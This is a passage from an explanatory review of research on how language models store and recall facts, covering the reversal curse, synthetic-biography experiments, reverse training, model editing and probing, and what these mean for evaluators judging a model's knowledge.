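| What is the major's luckiness modulo 5? | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Is this person's major luckier than that person's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| By how much? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

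These are the scores of Allen-Zhu and Li's models after finetuning on questions about 50,000 people. With 10,000 people, accuracy on odd and even months was only 75.9%, although there are just 12 months to sort. Accuracy on comparing majors stayed close to chance even with 2.5 million training examples. The near-perfect scores in the last column show that the models had both the attributes and the luckiness scores but couldn't combine them without writing the attribute down. Mixing written-out examples into the training data barely improved immediate answers, and extra practice at recalling the attributes didn't help much either.

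A model that gave a full date of birth correctly might still fail when asked only for the year, because the year always came after the month and day in the training text. GPT-4 had a similar problem in 2023. It could state the birth dates of the celebrities in one test 99% of the time, but when asked which of two people born between 1900 and 1910 was older, without writing the dates out, it was right 52.3% of the time.

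An evaluator therefore can't take a failure to use a fact as evidence that the model lacks it. Letting the model write before it answers fixes most of these failures, because the question gives the name and the model can recall the attribute from it. This helps much less with a reverse question, because the model would first have to write the name, which it can't retrieve.

### Training on reversed text

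Developers can add the missing order to the training data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. As in Kitouni and colleagues' experiments, the backwards copy has to keep some words together. Golovneva and colleagues tried reversing the order of tokens, of words, of words with names kept intact, and of random chunks of text.

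The amount of text that had to stay in order during reversal depended on what the model later had to produce. In a test with pairs of artificial names, some of them given in both orders, ordinary training scored 0% on the missing reversals. Reversing word by word scored 95.8% when the names were two words long but only 2.0% when they were five. Keeping names intact scored 100% at every length. Golovneva and colleagues then finetuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on invented celebrities like those of Berglund and colleagues. After ordinary finetuning, the model never produced the name from the description when the name had come first in training. It did so 89.7% of the time when names were kept intact during reversal, and 99.0% when random chunks were kept intact. Producing a description from a name was harder, because a description is longer, and only random chunks helped much,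 scoring 70.0% compared with 4.0% for ordinary finetuning.

The repaired models' accuracy still depended heavily on how the question was asked. On the biographies, a model trained on reversed text with names kept intact gave the right full name 99.0% of the time when the question listed all six attributes, but never when it listed only the date of birth. Golovneva and colleagues explain that the name comes after all the attributes in the reversed text, so the model associates the name with the combination of attributes. When asked for only the last name, the same model was right 0.3% of the time, because it had learned to produce a last name only after a first name.

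Training on reversed text helped less in pretraining. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens in each direction was better at naming celebrities given their parents than one trained on two trillion tokens forwards, but both did poorly. On standard benchmarks, the models trained in both directions averaged 0.6 to 1.8 points lower than the forward-only model, but they had trained on half as much distinct text.

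Reverse training is a remedy for developers, but it does little to help an auditor find out what a finished model knows. It works by adding the reversed fact to the training text. An auditor could do that only for facts they already knew, and a correct answer afterwards would show what they had just taught the model.

### Two entries for one fact

Coda-Forno and colleagues trained masked models that seemed to store a fact and its reverse as two entries. One was BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions. Other models in the study read left to right, but they trained on examples in which a copy of the sentence with blanks came before the complete sentence. To reconstruct "A > B" after reading "[blank] > B", such a model has to work out A from B.

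The left-to-right models also learned to reverse facts, but did worse on natural language. They correctly answered 45.0% of reverse questions about invented celebrities, about half of BERT-Large's score. BERT-Large did better than Allen-Zhu and Li would have expected, since they thought models of its kind were poor at storing facts even in the forward direction.

When training never hid the first entity, which Coda-Forno and colleagues call the source, reverse accuracy fell to 0% in the left-to-right models too. These models still had to write the source in the complete sentence, but they could copy it from the version with blanks. So practice at producing a name isn't enough, and training must also require the model to infer that name from the other one. In the left-to-right models, hiding the source in some examples was nearly sufficient for reversal. Masked models did well reliably only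 if training sometimes hid the second entity too.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested whether a model might associate A with B so loosely that either name prompts the other. If training had stated that "femp are more dangerous than glon", they gave the model the start of a false statement, "glon are more dangerous than …", and it never answered "femp". This showed that it had learned which entity goes where. They also trained a masked model that always saw B but never had to predict it, and it scored 0% on the *forward* question. They point out that developers often finetune chat models to predict only the answers in a conversation. They suggest that information appearing only in the questions might influence a model's behaviour without the model becoming able to state it, but they did not test this.

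The finding that a fact and its reverse have distant hidden states is based on 20 facts. For each fact, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded the hidden states where the model fills in the missing entity, once for the forward question and once for the reverse. They then compared the directions of these vectors. In the masked models, a fact was about as far from its reverse as from an unrelated fact.

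A rule could still connect states that are far apart, so Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a linear probe to find one. They gave it the difference between two states, either a fact's forward version minus its reverse or one fact minus a different fact, and it had to tell whether both states belonged to the same fact. In the left-to-right models, the probe did no better than chance when the other fact was unrelated or shared only the relation. In the masked models, it mainly failed when the other fact shared the same source. The paper gives opposite answers for the distances and the probe about which models group facts more closely by source, so the details of the geometry are unsettled.

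The probe mainly detects a constant shift from a fact to its reverse, so it could miss some linear links as well as the nonlinear ones that Coda-Forno and colleagues leave open. Suppose the state for a fact had two halves, (p, q), and the state for its reverse had them swapped, (q, p). Swapping halves is a linear operation, and it would link every fact to its reverse. But the difference between the states would be (p − q, q − p), which averages to zero over many facts if p and q have the same average. A linear probe on these differences would then do no better than chance. So the experiment rules out a constant shift, the simplest kind of link, but not every linear link.

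If the two-entry account is right, finding the internal record of "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" may not reveal everything the model can do with the fact, so each direction needs its own test. Removing the forward entry may leave a reverse entry intact, and failing to find a reverse entry doesn't show whether the model has a forward one.

### Changing a fact in one direction

If a model stores each direction of a fact separately, a researcher could also change one without affecting the other. Researchers can test this with model editing, which changes a model's answer to one question, usually by adjusting a small part of its weights. In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) made edits such as changing "Paris is the capital of France" to "Paris is the capital of England". They then asked the edited model for the capital of England and counted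 "Paris" as correct. The study has since been extended to newer models.

After edits with AlphaEdit, one of the strongest methods Xu and colleagues tested, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters gave the new answer to 98.45% of forward questions and 0.88% of reverse questions. No method that changes weights scored above 1% in reverse on this model. The test is harder than the one with invented celebrities because the model already has an answer to the reverse question, and it could still prefer "London" even if the edit made "Paris" more likely. But Xu and colleagues also measured log-probabilities, and for most methods the edit made the new answer no more likely, and sometimes less likely, while the old answer's probability barely changed. This resembles what Berglund and colleagues found after finetuning.

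The edited model did better at recognition. When asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of England was Paris, it answered yes 30.24% of the time, up from 0% before the edit. It may have used a forward lookup, since the question names Paris, or it may have become more likely to say yes in general. The test can't rule out the second explanation because yes was the right answer to every question.

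Putting the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt, without changing the weights, raised reverse recall to 51.78%. In most of the remaining errors, the model gave the old answer. Models with edited weights did better with the prompt than without it, but still worse than unedited models given the prompt.

Researchers who edit facts in language models have started to treat the two directions as separate targets. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between whether a model can express the reverse fact and whether an edit made in one direction takes effect when the model is asked in the other. It proposes making each edit in both directions.

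Kim and colleagues provide both the clearest case of separate entries and an exception. They edited their two models of invented families, one that could infer unseen reverse relations and one that could not. In each of 50 trials per model, they changed who a woman's husband was and checked whether the facts that follow also changed, such as who the man's wife was and who the children's father was. All the relations in the chosen families had appeared in training in both directions, so even the model that couldn't infer reversals had learned both directions of these marriages. In that model, the edit changed the husband almost every time but almost never changed the other facts, including the reverse statement of the same marriage.

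In the model that could infer reversals, the edits carried over to most of the related facts and did less damage to unrelated ones. Across the models, the accuracy of Kim and colleagues' matrix-based probe closely predicted how well edits spread (R² = 0.939, where 1 is a perfect fit). The edits spread best when made in layers 1 to 4, while the probe identified the relations most accurately in layers 6 to 9. These were small models trained on tidy data about artificial families, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether large pretrained models store any of their facts this way.

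## Memorised facts that finetuning and probes fail to recover

A model can also fail on forward questions about text that it has memorised almost perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, which examined what happens when the biographies lack variety. In their companion study of reverse questions, the biographies were varied enough for models to recall most facts from a person's name.

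### One biography per person

In the simplest version, each of the 100,000 invented people has only one biography. Anya Briar Forger's biography gives her date of birth (October 2, 1996), then her birthplace (Princeton), university (Massachusetts Institute of Technology), major (Communications), employer (Meta Platforms) and place of work (Menlo Park). Every biography has six sentences in this order, and the full name appears only in the first. Allen-Zhu and Li picked the wording of each sentence from about 50 templates. They drew the attributes independently at random, except that the place of work follows from the employer. General knowledge can't help a model guess that Forger worked for Meta, so a model that completes that sentence correctly must have memorised her employer.

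The researchers trained a small transformer with 124 million parameters on the biographies alone, for 540 passes. Given the text up to an attribute, the trained model predicted the attribute's first token correctly over 99% of the time. As in the companion study, they then finetuned it on questions about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half, which it could answer only from the biographies. All the questions were forward, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?"

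When finetuning could change all the weights, the model learned to answer questions about the first half almost perfectly but failed on the other half. LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, did slightly better, with a mean accuracy of 9.7% over the six questions. A model with 682 million parameters that had been trained on the biographies 1,350 times also failed.

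Allen-Zhu and Li also describe the accuracy as 0%, which doesn't match a mean of 9.7%. Most of the difference comes from the date of birth, which the model got right for 33% of people. Its accuracy on the other five questions must therefore have averaged about 5%. Always giving the most common answer would score about 3% on those five, mainly because 13.7% of the companies have their headquarters in New York. It would be fairer to say that the model did little better than guessing on five of the six attributes. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the higher score for dates of birth to their position, because the date always comes straight after the name.

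### Training text that makes the facts extractable

Allen-Zhu and Li then changed the training text while keeping the facts the same.

| Training text | Mean accuracy on people left out of the finetuning |
|---|---|
| One biography each, sentences in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One biography each, sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five biographies each, differently worded, in the same order | 41% |
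| Five biographies each, identically worded, in random orders | 70% |
| Five biographies each, differently worded, in random orders | 96.6% |
| One biography each in the same order, mixed with questions about half of the people | 86.6% |
| One biography each in a random order, plus varied biographies of 100,000 other people | 86.8% |

Several biographies of the same person help because they all share the name. If the employer sometimes comes before the university and sometimes after it, the model can't rely on the university to predict the employer. Shuffling each person's sentences once doesn't have this effect, because the model still sees them in only one order. The result with a single shuffle also shows that placing an attribute next to the name isn't enough to make it extractable. One attribute of each person came straight after the name, so a model that could extract only those attributes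 would have averaged at least 16.7%, but the model averaged 4.4%.

The 86.6% comes from what Allen-Zhu and Li call mixed training, in which the model sees the questions alongside the biographies from the start instead of afterwards. On more natural biographies written by a Llama model, accuracy was 77.7%. The model first learned facts about half of the people from the questions, and only later connected them with the biographies and could answer questions about the other half. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test. Their mixture was 80% questions, a far higher share than in ordinary pretraining, and accuracy fell when they used a smaller share.

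The last row of the table matters most for deployed models. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people, whom they call celebrities, with five varied biographies each. They finetuned only on questions about the celebrities, then asked about the original group, whose biographies had not changed. Accuracy rose to 86.8%, from a baseline of 4.4% for single biographies in random order. With the Llama-written biographies, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding Wikipedia articles and books instead of celebrities didn't have this effect, and celebrities helped less when their biographies were formatted differently from the original group's.

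An evaluator therefore can't tell from a document alone whether a model trained on it can answer questions about it. That also depends on how the rest of the training text presents similar facts. The many varied articles about famous actors probably help a model answer questions about a little-known one, but a fact in an unusual kind of record may not get such help.

Training in both directions did not solve the problem either. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a BERT-style version of their transformer to restore hidden words, for about twice as long as the left-to-right model. It could answer questions about birth dates and majors but struggled with the other attributes, even when the biographies were varied. Their explanation is that one word of "Bellevue, WA" is easiest to restore from the other, so the model links the city to the state instead of to the person. By this account, birth dates and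 many majors avoid the problem because the parts of a date don't predict each other and many majors are a single word. Kitouni and colleagues saw a similar weakness when they hid a fixed share of tokens.

### Reading attributes at six points in a biography

To find out why the models failed, Allen-Zhu and Li probed them before any finetuning on questions. Their first method, position probing, works as follows:

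1. Feed a biography to the model and stop just before each of the six attributes. For Forger's employer, this is the word "at" in "She had a professional role at".
2. Record the hidden state in the last layer at each of these points.
3. For each point and each attribute still to come, train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the hidden state, using the biographies of half of the people.
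4. Test the classifiers on the other half.

If the model has linked the employer to the name, the probe should recover the employer at the first point, before the text has given any attribute. The table shows how often the probe correctly predicted an attribute's first token. The guessing scores vary because the values of some attributes often start with the same token, such as "University".

| Attribute | Guessing | One biography: just before the previous attribute | One biography: just before this attribute | Five varied and shuffled biographies: at the first point |
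|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 2.5% | 5.9% | 100% | 100% |
| University | 37.0% | 37.1% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Major | 4.0% | 5.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Employer | 1.5% | 2.4% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Place of work | 14.8% | 69.1% | 100% | 99.8% |

Just before "Communications", the model has read Forger's name, date of birth, birthplace and university, but on biographies like hers the probe finds the right employer at that point only 2.4% of the time. One sentence later, just before "Meta Platforms", it is almost always right. The place of work is also partly readable there, one attribute early, presumably because the hidden state already contains the employer, which determines it.

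Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the model has learned something like "the person who was born on October 2, 1996 and studied at MIT works for Meta" rather than "Anya Briar Forger works for Meta". The training loss doesn't penalise this, because the model can predict "Meta" from the other attributes without using the name. With 200 birthplaces, 300 universities and 100 majors, there are six million combinations for 100,000 people, so these three attributes identify a person about 98% of the time. The question about Forger's employer contains her name but none of her other attributes, so it lacks the context that the stored fact depends on.

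The words "She had a professional role at" also come just before the jump in the probe's accuracy, and could explain it instead. The model might retrieve the employer from the name, but only when an employer comes next in the text. The results for single biographies in random order suggest that this timing matters. If a probe could read an attribute only when it was the next one in the text, it would be right about 17%, 20%, 25%, 33%, 50% and 100% of the time at the six points. The actual scores for the birthplace were 19.2%, 22.9%, 28.5%, 36.8%, 53.3% and 100%. At each point, the hidden state contained little beyond the attribute the model was about to write.

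Timing can't be the whole explanation, because a question also specifies a particular attribute and the models still failed. Allen-Zhu and Li found more direct evidence by arranging the sentences in three ordered pairs, such as university then major, and shuffling only the order of the pairs. The probe was much better at predicting the major once the model had read the university.

Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, separated the two kinds of cue by shortening the text. They finetuned pretrained models on biographies that gave attributes in a fixed order, then trained a linear probe to read an attribute from different parts of the preceding text. One version kept only the name and the words that introduce the attribute, as in "Meghan Charles was involved in work as". For the person's job, which came fourth, the probe reached only 47.8%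 of its full-text accuracy in a Llama model that had learned the biographies first and the questions later, compared with 81.6% in a model trained on both together. Dropping the introducing words also reduced accuracy substantially. The probe therefore needed those words, and in the model trained in two stages it often needed the earlier sentences too.

### Reading attributes from the name alone

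Position probing depends on the exact text of a biography, so Allen-Zhu and Li also used query probing, which is closer to asking a question. They gave the model only a person's full name between a start token and an end token, recorded the last layer's hidden state at the end token, and trained a linear classifier to predict each attribute from it. High accuracy would mean that the model encodes the attribute in that hidden state when given only the name.

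Across the different versions of the training text, the accuracy of query probing closely followed the accuracy of finetuning. The probe could read the attributes from the name where finetuned models could answer questions, and mostly failed where they couldn't. The same was true of the BERT-style model, and of the original group after Allen-Zhu and Li added the celebrities.

The model has therefore stored Forger's employer, since it completes her biography correctly, but the fact isn't extractable. The probe and the question both fail because they start from her name, and the name doesn't bring the employer into the hidden states. This is the unretrieved case described at the start, but in the forward direction.

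When finetuning and a probe both fail to recover a fact, the second failure adds much less evidence that the model doesn't contain it than an auditor might think, because the two tests fail together. In the single-biography model, position probing finds the employer only where the model is about to write it anyway, so it adds little to an ordinary test. With varied biographies, the probe can read the employer several sentences in advance, but those models can also answer the question.

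The simplest way to recover such a fact is probably to let the model write. If an evaluator typed "Anya Briar Forger was born on", a model that had memorised her biography could give the date and continue through her birthplace, university and major to her employer, with each sentence providing context for the next. Calderon and colleagues' encoding test uses the same idea. Finetuning on short answers doesn't let the model build up this context, and neither does query probing, which reads a single hidden state. However, the evaluator has to guess how the document begins, and an early mistake could make the model continue with someone else's biography.

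### Whether a different probe would succeed

Linear probes can miss information stored in a more complicated form, as Coda-Forno and colleagues' probe on pairs of hidden states may have done. Allen-Zhu and Li partly allowed for this by adding small trainable changes to the attention weights during position probing, but accuracy on the single biographies didn't improve significantly. Finetuning all the weights is a more powerful test because it can change both how the model processes the name and how it reads out the answer. The finetuned model answered almost perfectly about the people in the finetuning questions but failed on the rest. A more complex probe would also be prone to memorising its training examples. Learning from 50,000 examples failed to find any trace of the employer in the name's hidden state, though this doesn't prove that none exists.

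Finetuning can also damage the facts it is meant to bring out, but this can't be the main cause of the failure, because the probes left the transformer's layers untouched and failed on the same attributes. *How do language models learn facts?* reports that finetuning a model on new people quickly corrupts what it has stored about the old ones, and traces the damage to the feed-forward layers. Allen-Zhu and Li's finetuning questions, by contrast, were about people the model had already learned, and LoRA left the original weights in place, but accuracy remained low.

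The probes did change one part of the model, the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector. Allen-Zhu and Li let training adjust this layer because a bare name is an unfamiliar input. They limited the adjustment to rank 2 for position probing and rank 16 for query probing, so the changes to all the token vectors are combinations of 2 or 16 directions. This still adds about 102,000 trainable numbers for position probing and about 816,000 for query probing, and the hidden states that the probes read no longer come from a completely frozen model.

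When a probe succeeded, the adjustment could not have supplied the facts, because the probe's training examples contain no information about the test people, and their attributes are unrelated to the first, middle and last names that they share with others. When a probe failed, it found nothing even with the adjustment's help. Larger adjustments, of rank 4 for position probing and rank 64 for query probing, made little difference.

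A probe may also learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's hidden states, so researchers compare it with a probe trained on meaningless labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced this comparison in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label from the same set of 45 and trained probes to predict those labels. They call the difference in accuracy between the two tasks the probe's selectivity.

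A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but made the probe far better at memorising. Limiting that layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a common safeguard that randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, didn't reliably help.

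Not everyone accepts selectivity as a reason to prefer simple probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions why a probe should be penalised for being able to memorise, and argues that researchers need more complex probes to avoid underestimating what a model has learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task drops sharply when the hidden states come from a random model, so this accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe's capacity. Control tasks nevertheless remain a standard baseline, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, recommends them.

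The biography experiments have something like a control task built in, because Forger's employer is a random label for her name. Hewitt and Liang's probes could score well on random labels because most of the words in the test set had also appeared in training. Allen-Zhu and Li tested their probes on people whose labels the probes had never seen, so a probe that had only memorised would have done no better than guessing. When a probe predicts those people's employers correctly, the information must come from the language model. Low selectivity would be a reason to distrust a probe that succeeds, but a control task can't show whether a probe failed because it was too weak.

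### Larger and pretrained models

Allen-Zhu and Li used small models trained only on biographies. In later work they report similar results for models with a billion parameters and data on 20 million people, but a model already trained on ordinary text might store new facts differently.

Zhang and colleagues finetuned three pretrained models of 2.8 to 4 billion parameters, from the Llama, Pythia and Qwen families, on biographies of 10,000 invented people and questions about half of them. On questions about the other half, models that learned the biographies first and the questions afterwards scored more than 38 percentage points lower than models that learned both together. Both kinds of model reproduced the biographies and answered the training questions well, so the gap was in retrieving the memorised facts.

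Zhang and colleagues also used a probe to separate storage from retrieval more cleanly than Allen-Zhu and Li did. They trained a linear probe on hidden states from questions, then applied it to hidden states from the matching biographies and from questions about other people. In models trained in two stages, the probe read most facts correctly from the biography but few from the question. In models trained on biographies and questions together, it could usually read them from either. For one attribute, 76% of people in the mixed model had similar hidden states for the biography and the question, compared with 20% in the two-stage model. They attribute the difference to the training updates. When a model learns the two formats together, the updates from a biography and from a question about the same fact mostly push the hidden states in the same direction.

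Zhang and colleagues call this causal evidence that mismatched hidden states make recall fail. Keeping the probe fixed shows that the hidden states differ, but a causal claim would need an intervention, such as replacing the question's hidden state with the biography's and checking whether the model then answers correctly. Their results also concern facts learned in finetuning, so they may not apply to those learned in pretraining.

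The effect of position appears in larger models too. Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the answer?*, trained Llama 2 models on 3,000 invented biographies with nine attributes each, always in the same order and the same words. The models answered questions about the first sentence accurately but struggled with those about the middle and end. To confirm that position was responsible, they moved the sentence about the date of birth to different places and trained a new model for each. Accuracy on the same fact depended heavily on where the sentence stood, which supports Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation of their 33%. Saito and colleagues found the same weakness with Wikipedia articles about films and in models of up to 70 billion parameters.

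This experiment mixed questions and documents throughout training, unlike Allen-Zhu and Li's basic experiment, so mixed training doesn't always solve the problem. Replacing some input tokens with random ones helped. The model still had to predict the original text, but it couldn't depend on any particular earlier word. *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) similarly reports that more varied training made facts from invented biographies easier to extract, even before finetuning on questions.

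*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest challenge to Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion. Wu and colleagues had pretrained models memorise pairs of invented names joined by a meaningless token, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] stood for "mother". The models saw 100 facts for each of five relations, always in the same form. After 20 passes over the facts, a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 36% of ordinary questions about them correctly. Accuracy rose to 76% after one pass of finetuning on half of the facts, with a single wording of the question for each relation. In a test with facts about authors, finetuning on one memorised fact produced about the same accuracy. Eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters all improved substantially after finetuning.

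So a model can memorise a fact in one fixed form and still learn to answer questions about it. This contradicts the broad claim that memorised facts can't be recovered unless the training text varies, but it fits Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation for their failures. Wu and colleagues' training sentences contained only a name and a token for the relation before the answer, so the model could not rely on a birthplace or university to predict it. Finetuning only had to teach the model that "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" means the same as "Gene Finley [X]". When Wu and colleagues left out the token and had the model memorise bare pairs of names, it could no longer generalise. Pretraining probably also helped, since their models already understood the questions. For an evaluator, it matters which words the model used to predict the fact in training, and whether the question contains them or something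 the model can learn to treat as equivalent.

Wu and colleagues also had a small success with reverse questions. After a model had memorised facts about mothers in the forward order, they finetuned it on reverse questions about some of those facts and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose from 0% to 26%, compared with 1% after ordinary finetuning, and more rounds of memorisation increased it further. Similar finetuning had recovered almost no facts from Allen-Zhu and Li's models. The new result covers only one relation, 100 facts and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but it means that finetuning on other facts can sometimes recover a fact in the reverse direction. An evaluator should therefore try it before concluding that the fact can't be recovered.

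## Question tests on deployed models, and how their scores mislead

In the training experiments, the researchers chose the text, so they knew which facts a model had seen and in which order. Someone evaluating a deployed model usually has no access to the training text or the weights, so they have to judge what the model knows from its answers.

### The celebrity test

Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It succeeded 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave GPT-4 each of those parents and asked for the child. It succeeded 33% of the time, even though they asked each question ten times and counted it as a success if any answer was correct. The paper elsewhere gives 28%, which may be the average for single answers.

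The 79% covers all the celebrities' parents, while the 33% covers only parents GPT-4 had already named, so its forward score on that set is 100% by construction. This selection makes the gap look larger because it leaves out any pairs GPT-4 could have answered only in reverse, but it can't explain the whole gap. If 1,573 successes are 79% of the total, there were about 2,000 forward questions, and the selection left out about 420 pairs. Even if GPT-4 could have named the child in all of those, its reverse score over all the pairs would have been about 47%.

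Other weaknesses are harder to measure. The order of the names in GPT-4's training text is unknown, and a parent with a common name may share it with many other people. Berglund and colleagues also warn that a slightly different prompt could have raised the score. Refusal training may have lowered GPT-4's score, but the Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming parents than children.

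No one seems to have published a repeat of this test on models from 2025 or 2026. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, still illustrates the reversal curse with GPT-4's answer from 2023. More recent studies tend to finetune newer models on pairs of their own, as Jeon and colleagues did with Qwen 3.5. This tests how models learn new facts rather than what they already know. The Cruise example would be a poor choice for a repeat because many articles about the reversal curse now mention his mother's name before his.

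### Profiles of 2,150 facts

Calderon and colleagues ask several questions about each fact and sort the facts by the pattern of answers. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. One of them is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The page names Love and Money before Paterson, so the forward question asks for the bassist and the reverse question asks for the band. Each fact has ten questions:

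- two encoding tests, which supply the page's text up to the answer
- two forward and two reverse questions, one of each close to the page's wording and the other conversational
- a multiple-choice version of each of those four questions, with three plausible wrong options

A language model wrote the questions, and Calderon and colleagues used web searches to find any that had more than one correct answer. They dropped a fact if any of its questions did.

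They tested 13 models with and without thinking, meaning text that a model writes for itself before it answers. Each model answered each question eight times, and another language model graded the answers. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i),

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. As before, a fact counts as encoded if the grade is above 0.5 on either encoding test, and as known if it is above 0.5 on all four open questions. Calderon and colleagues always measure encoding without thinking, so that the model can't work out the answer from other facts. Combining the two measures gives five profiles, shown here with the percentage of facts in each for three of the models.

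| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

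Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. The paper's introduction gives this range as 25% to 33%. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they couldn't recall directly, but less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

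An ordinary accuracy score would count all these failures as the same kind of error. Of the facts GPT-5.2 didn't know even with thinking, over 70% were recall failures. In the Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85% to 23%, but recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The larger model stored many more facts but couldn't recall many of them.

Here, "encoded" means only that the model can get from the earlier entity to the later one with the help of the preceding passage. Both encoding tests run in this forward direction because a passage leading up to the reverse answer would often contain that answer, usually in the page's title. By this standard, Allen-Zhu and Li's single-biography model encoded Anya Briar Forger's employer, which it could produce only after the rest of her biography.

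The high encoding rates may also not apply to other kinds of text. Wikipedia's opening paragraphs are probably among the most repeated texts in a model's training data, while a dangerous fact in an obscure report might appear only once. Even within Wikipedia, a page's popularity mattered, mainly for recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-read fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-read fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-read pages and 84.6% of those from the most-read pages.

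### Reverse questions with and without options

When answering without thinking, GPT-5 got both forward questions right for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions right for 74%. All but one of the 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did worse in reverse. The direction of the question mattered more than its wording, since conversational wording made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests.

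A gap of nine points is small compared with the near-total failures in the training experiments. One likely reason is that other texts give many of the facts in the opposite order. GPT-5's scores are some evidence for this. It could answer questions in both directions for about 65% of its encoded facts, so for roughly 9% it could answer the reverse questions but not the forward ones. The order on the page is therefore an unreliable guide to the order in which the model learned the fact.

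The reverse questions also contain extra clues. *There's Still Tomorrow* was one of several films that premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the reverse question has to add that Paola Cortellesi directed it. A model that can name her films could answer without recalling the film from the festival. WikiProfile therefore probably underestimates how hard a pure reversal is.

When given four options, the models did about as well on reverse questions as on forward ones, and 9 of the 13 did better on the reverse ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have linked the two entities in both directions but fail to recall the answer when the question reverses the training order. But the options also let a model look up the fact in the forward direction, here from "Love and Money" to its bassist, which could explain the result without a two-way link.

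### Which training order lets a model choose correctly

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, tested multiple-choice questions on models whose training order they controlled. They finetuned six chat models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, using only facts that appeared in one order. They asked about each celebrity in both directions, once with four answer options and once with none. The wrong options came from the same set of celebrities, so a model could not rule them out as unfamiliar. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the six models.

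| Order in training | Question gives | Direction | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | Forward | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Description | Reverse | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Description | Forward | 85–94% | 22–31% |
| Description first | Name | Reverse | 5–11% | 24–28% |

For facts stated with the name first, the results resemble those of Calderon and colleagues. The models couldn't produce the name from the description, but they could usually pick it from a list. For facts stated with the description first, the models scored no better on multiple-choice questions in either direction than the 25% expected from guessing. They could name Uriah Hawthorne when asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", but they chose at random when given his name and three others. Two models with 70 billion parameters did the same. One of them scored 95.8%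 on the open forward question and 26.7% when given options.

This is strong evidence against a two-way link, at least for facts learned in finetuning. If training in either order had linked the entities both ways, the models should have recognised the answers whichever entity came first. But simple forward lookup doesn't explain the results either. A model that started from whichever entity came first in training could have gone from the description to "Uriah Hawthorne" and matched that name to an option. Lin and colleagues propose that models start their recall from names, which works only if the training text went from the name to the description.

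Several other results support their explanation. When Lin and colleagues asked the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, what they wrote began with a name 70% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the question. One model wrote that Xavier Pendleton, a wrong option, had composed "Abyssal Melodies", and then chose him. Attention measurements in the middle and later layers of two Llama 2 models also indicated that names influenced the choice more than descriptions did.

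The habit may come from ordinary writing. Lin and colleagues found that a person's name was the subject in 76.9% of sampled English Wikipedia sentences that mention people, but they didn't test whether this causes the effect. The effect isn't limited to people, since models also passed the multiple-choice test on invented novels only when the title had come before the plot.

More training did not remove the effect. Scores on description-first facts stayed near chance after 20 passes through the data instead of 3, and after the models had practised multiple-choice questions about other celebrities. Training two Llama 2 models to fill in blanks raised their scores on open-ended reverse questions about name-first facts to around 90%, but barely improved their multiple-choice scores on description-first facts. Models can therefore be worse at recognising an answer than at recalling one, although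 evaluators usually expect recognition to be easier.

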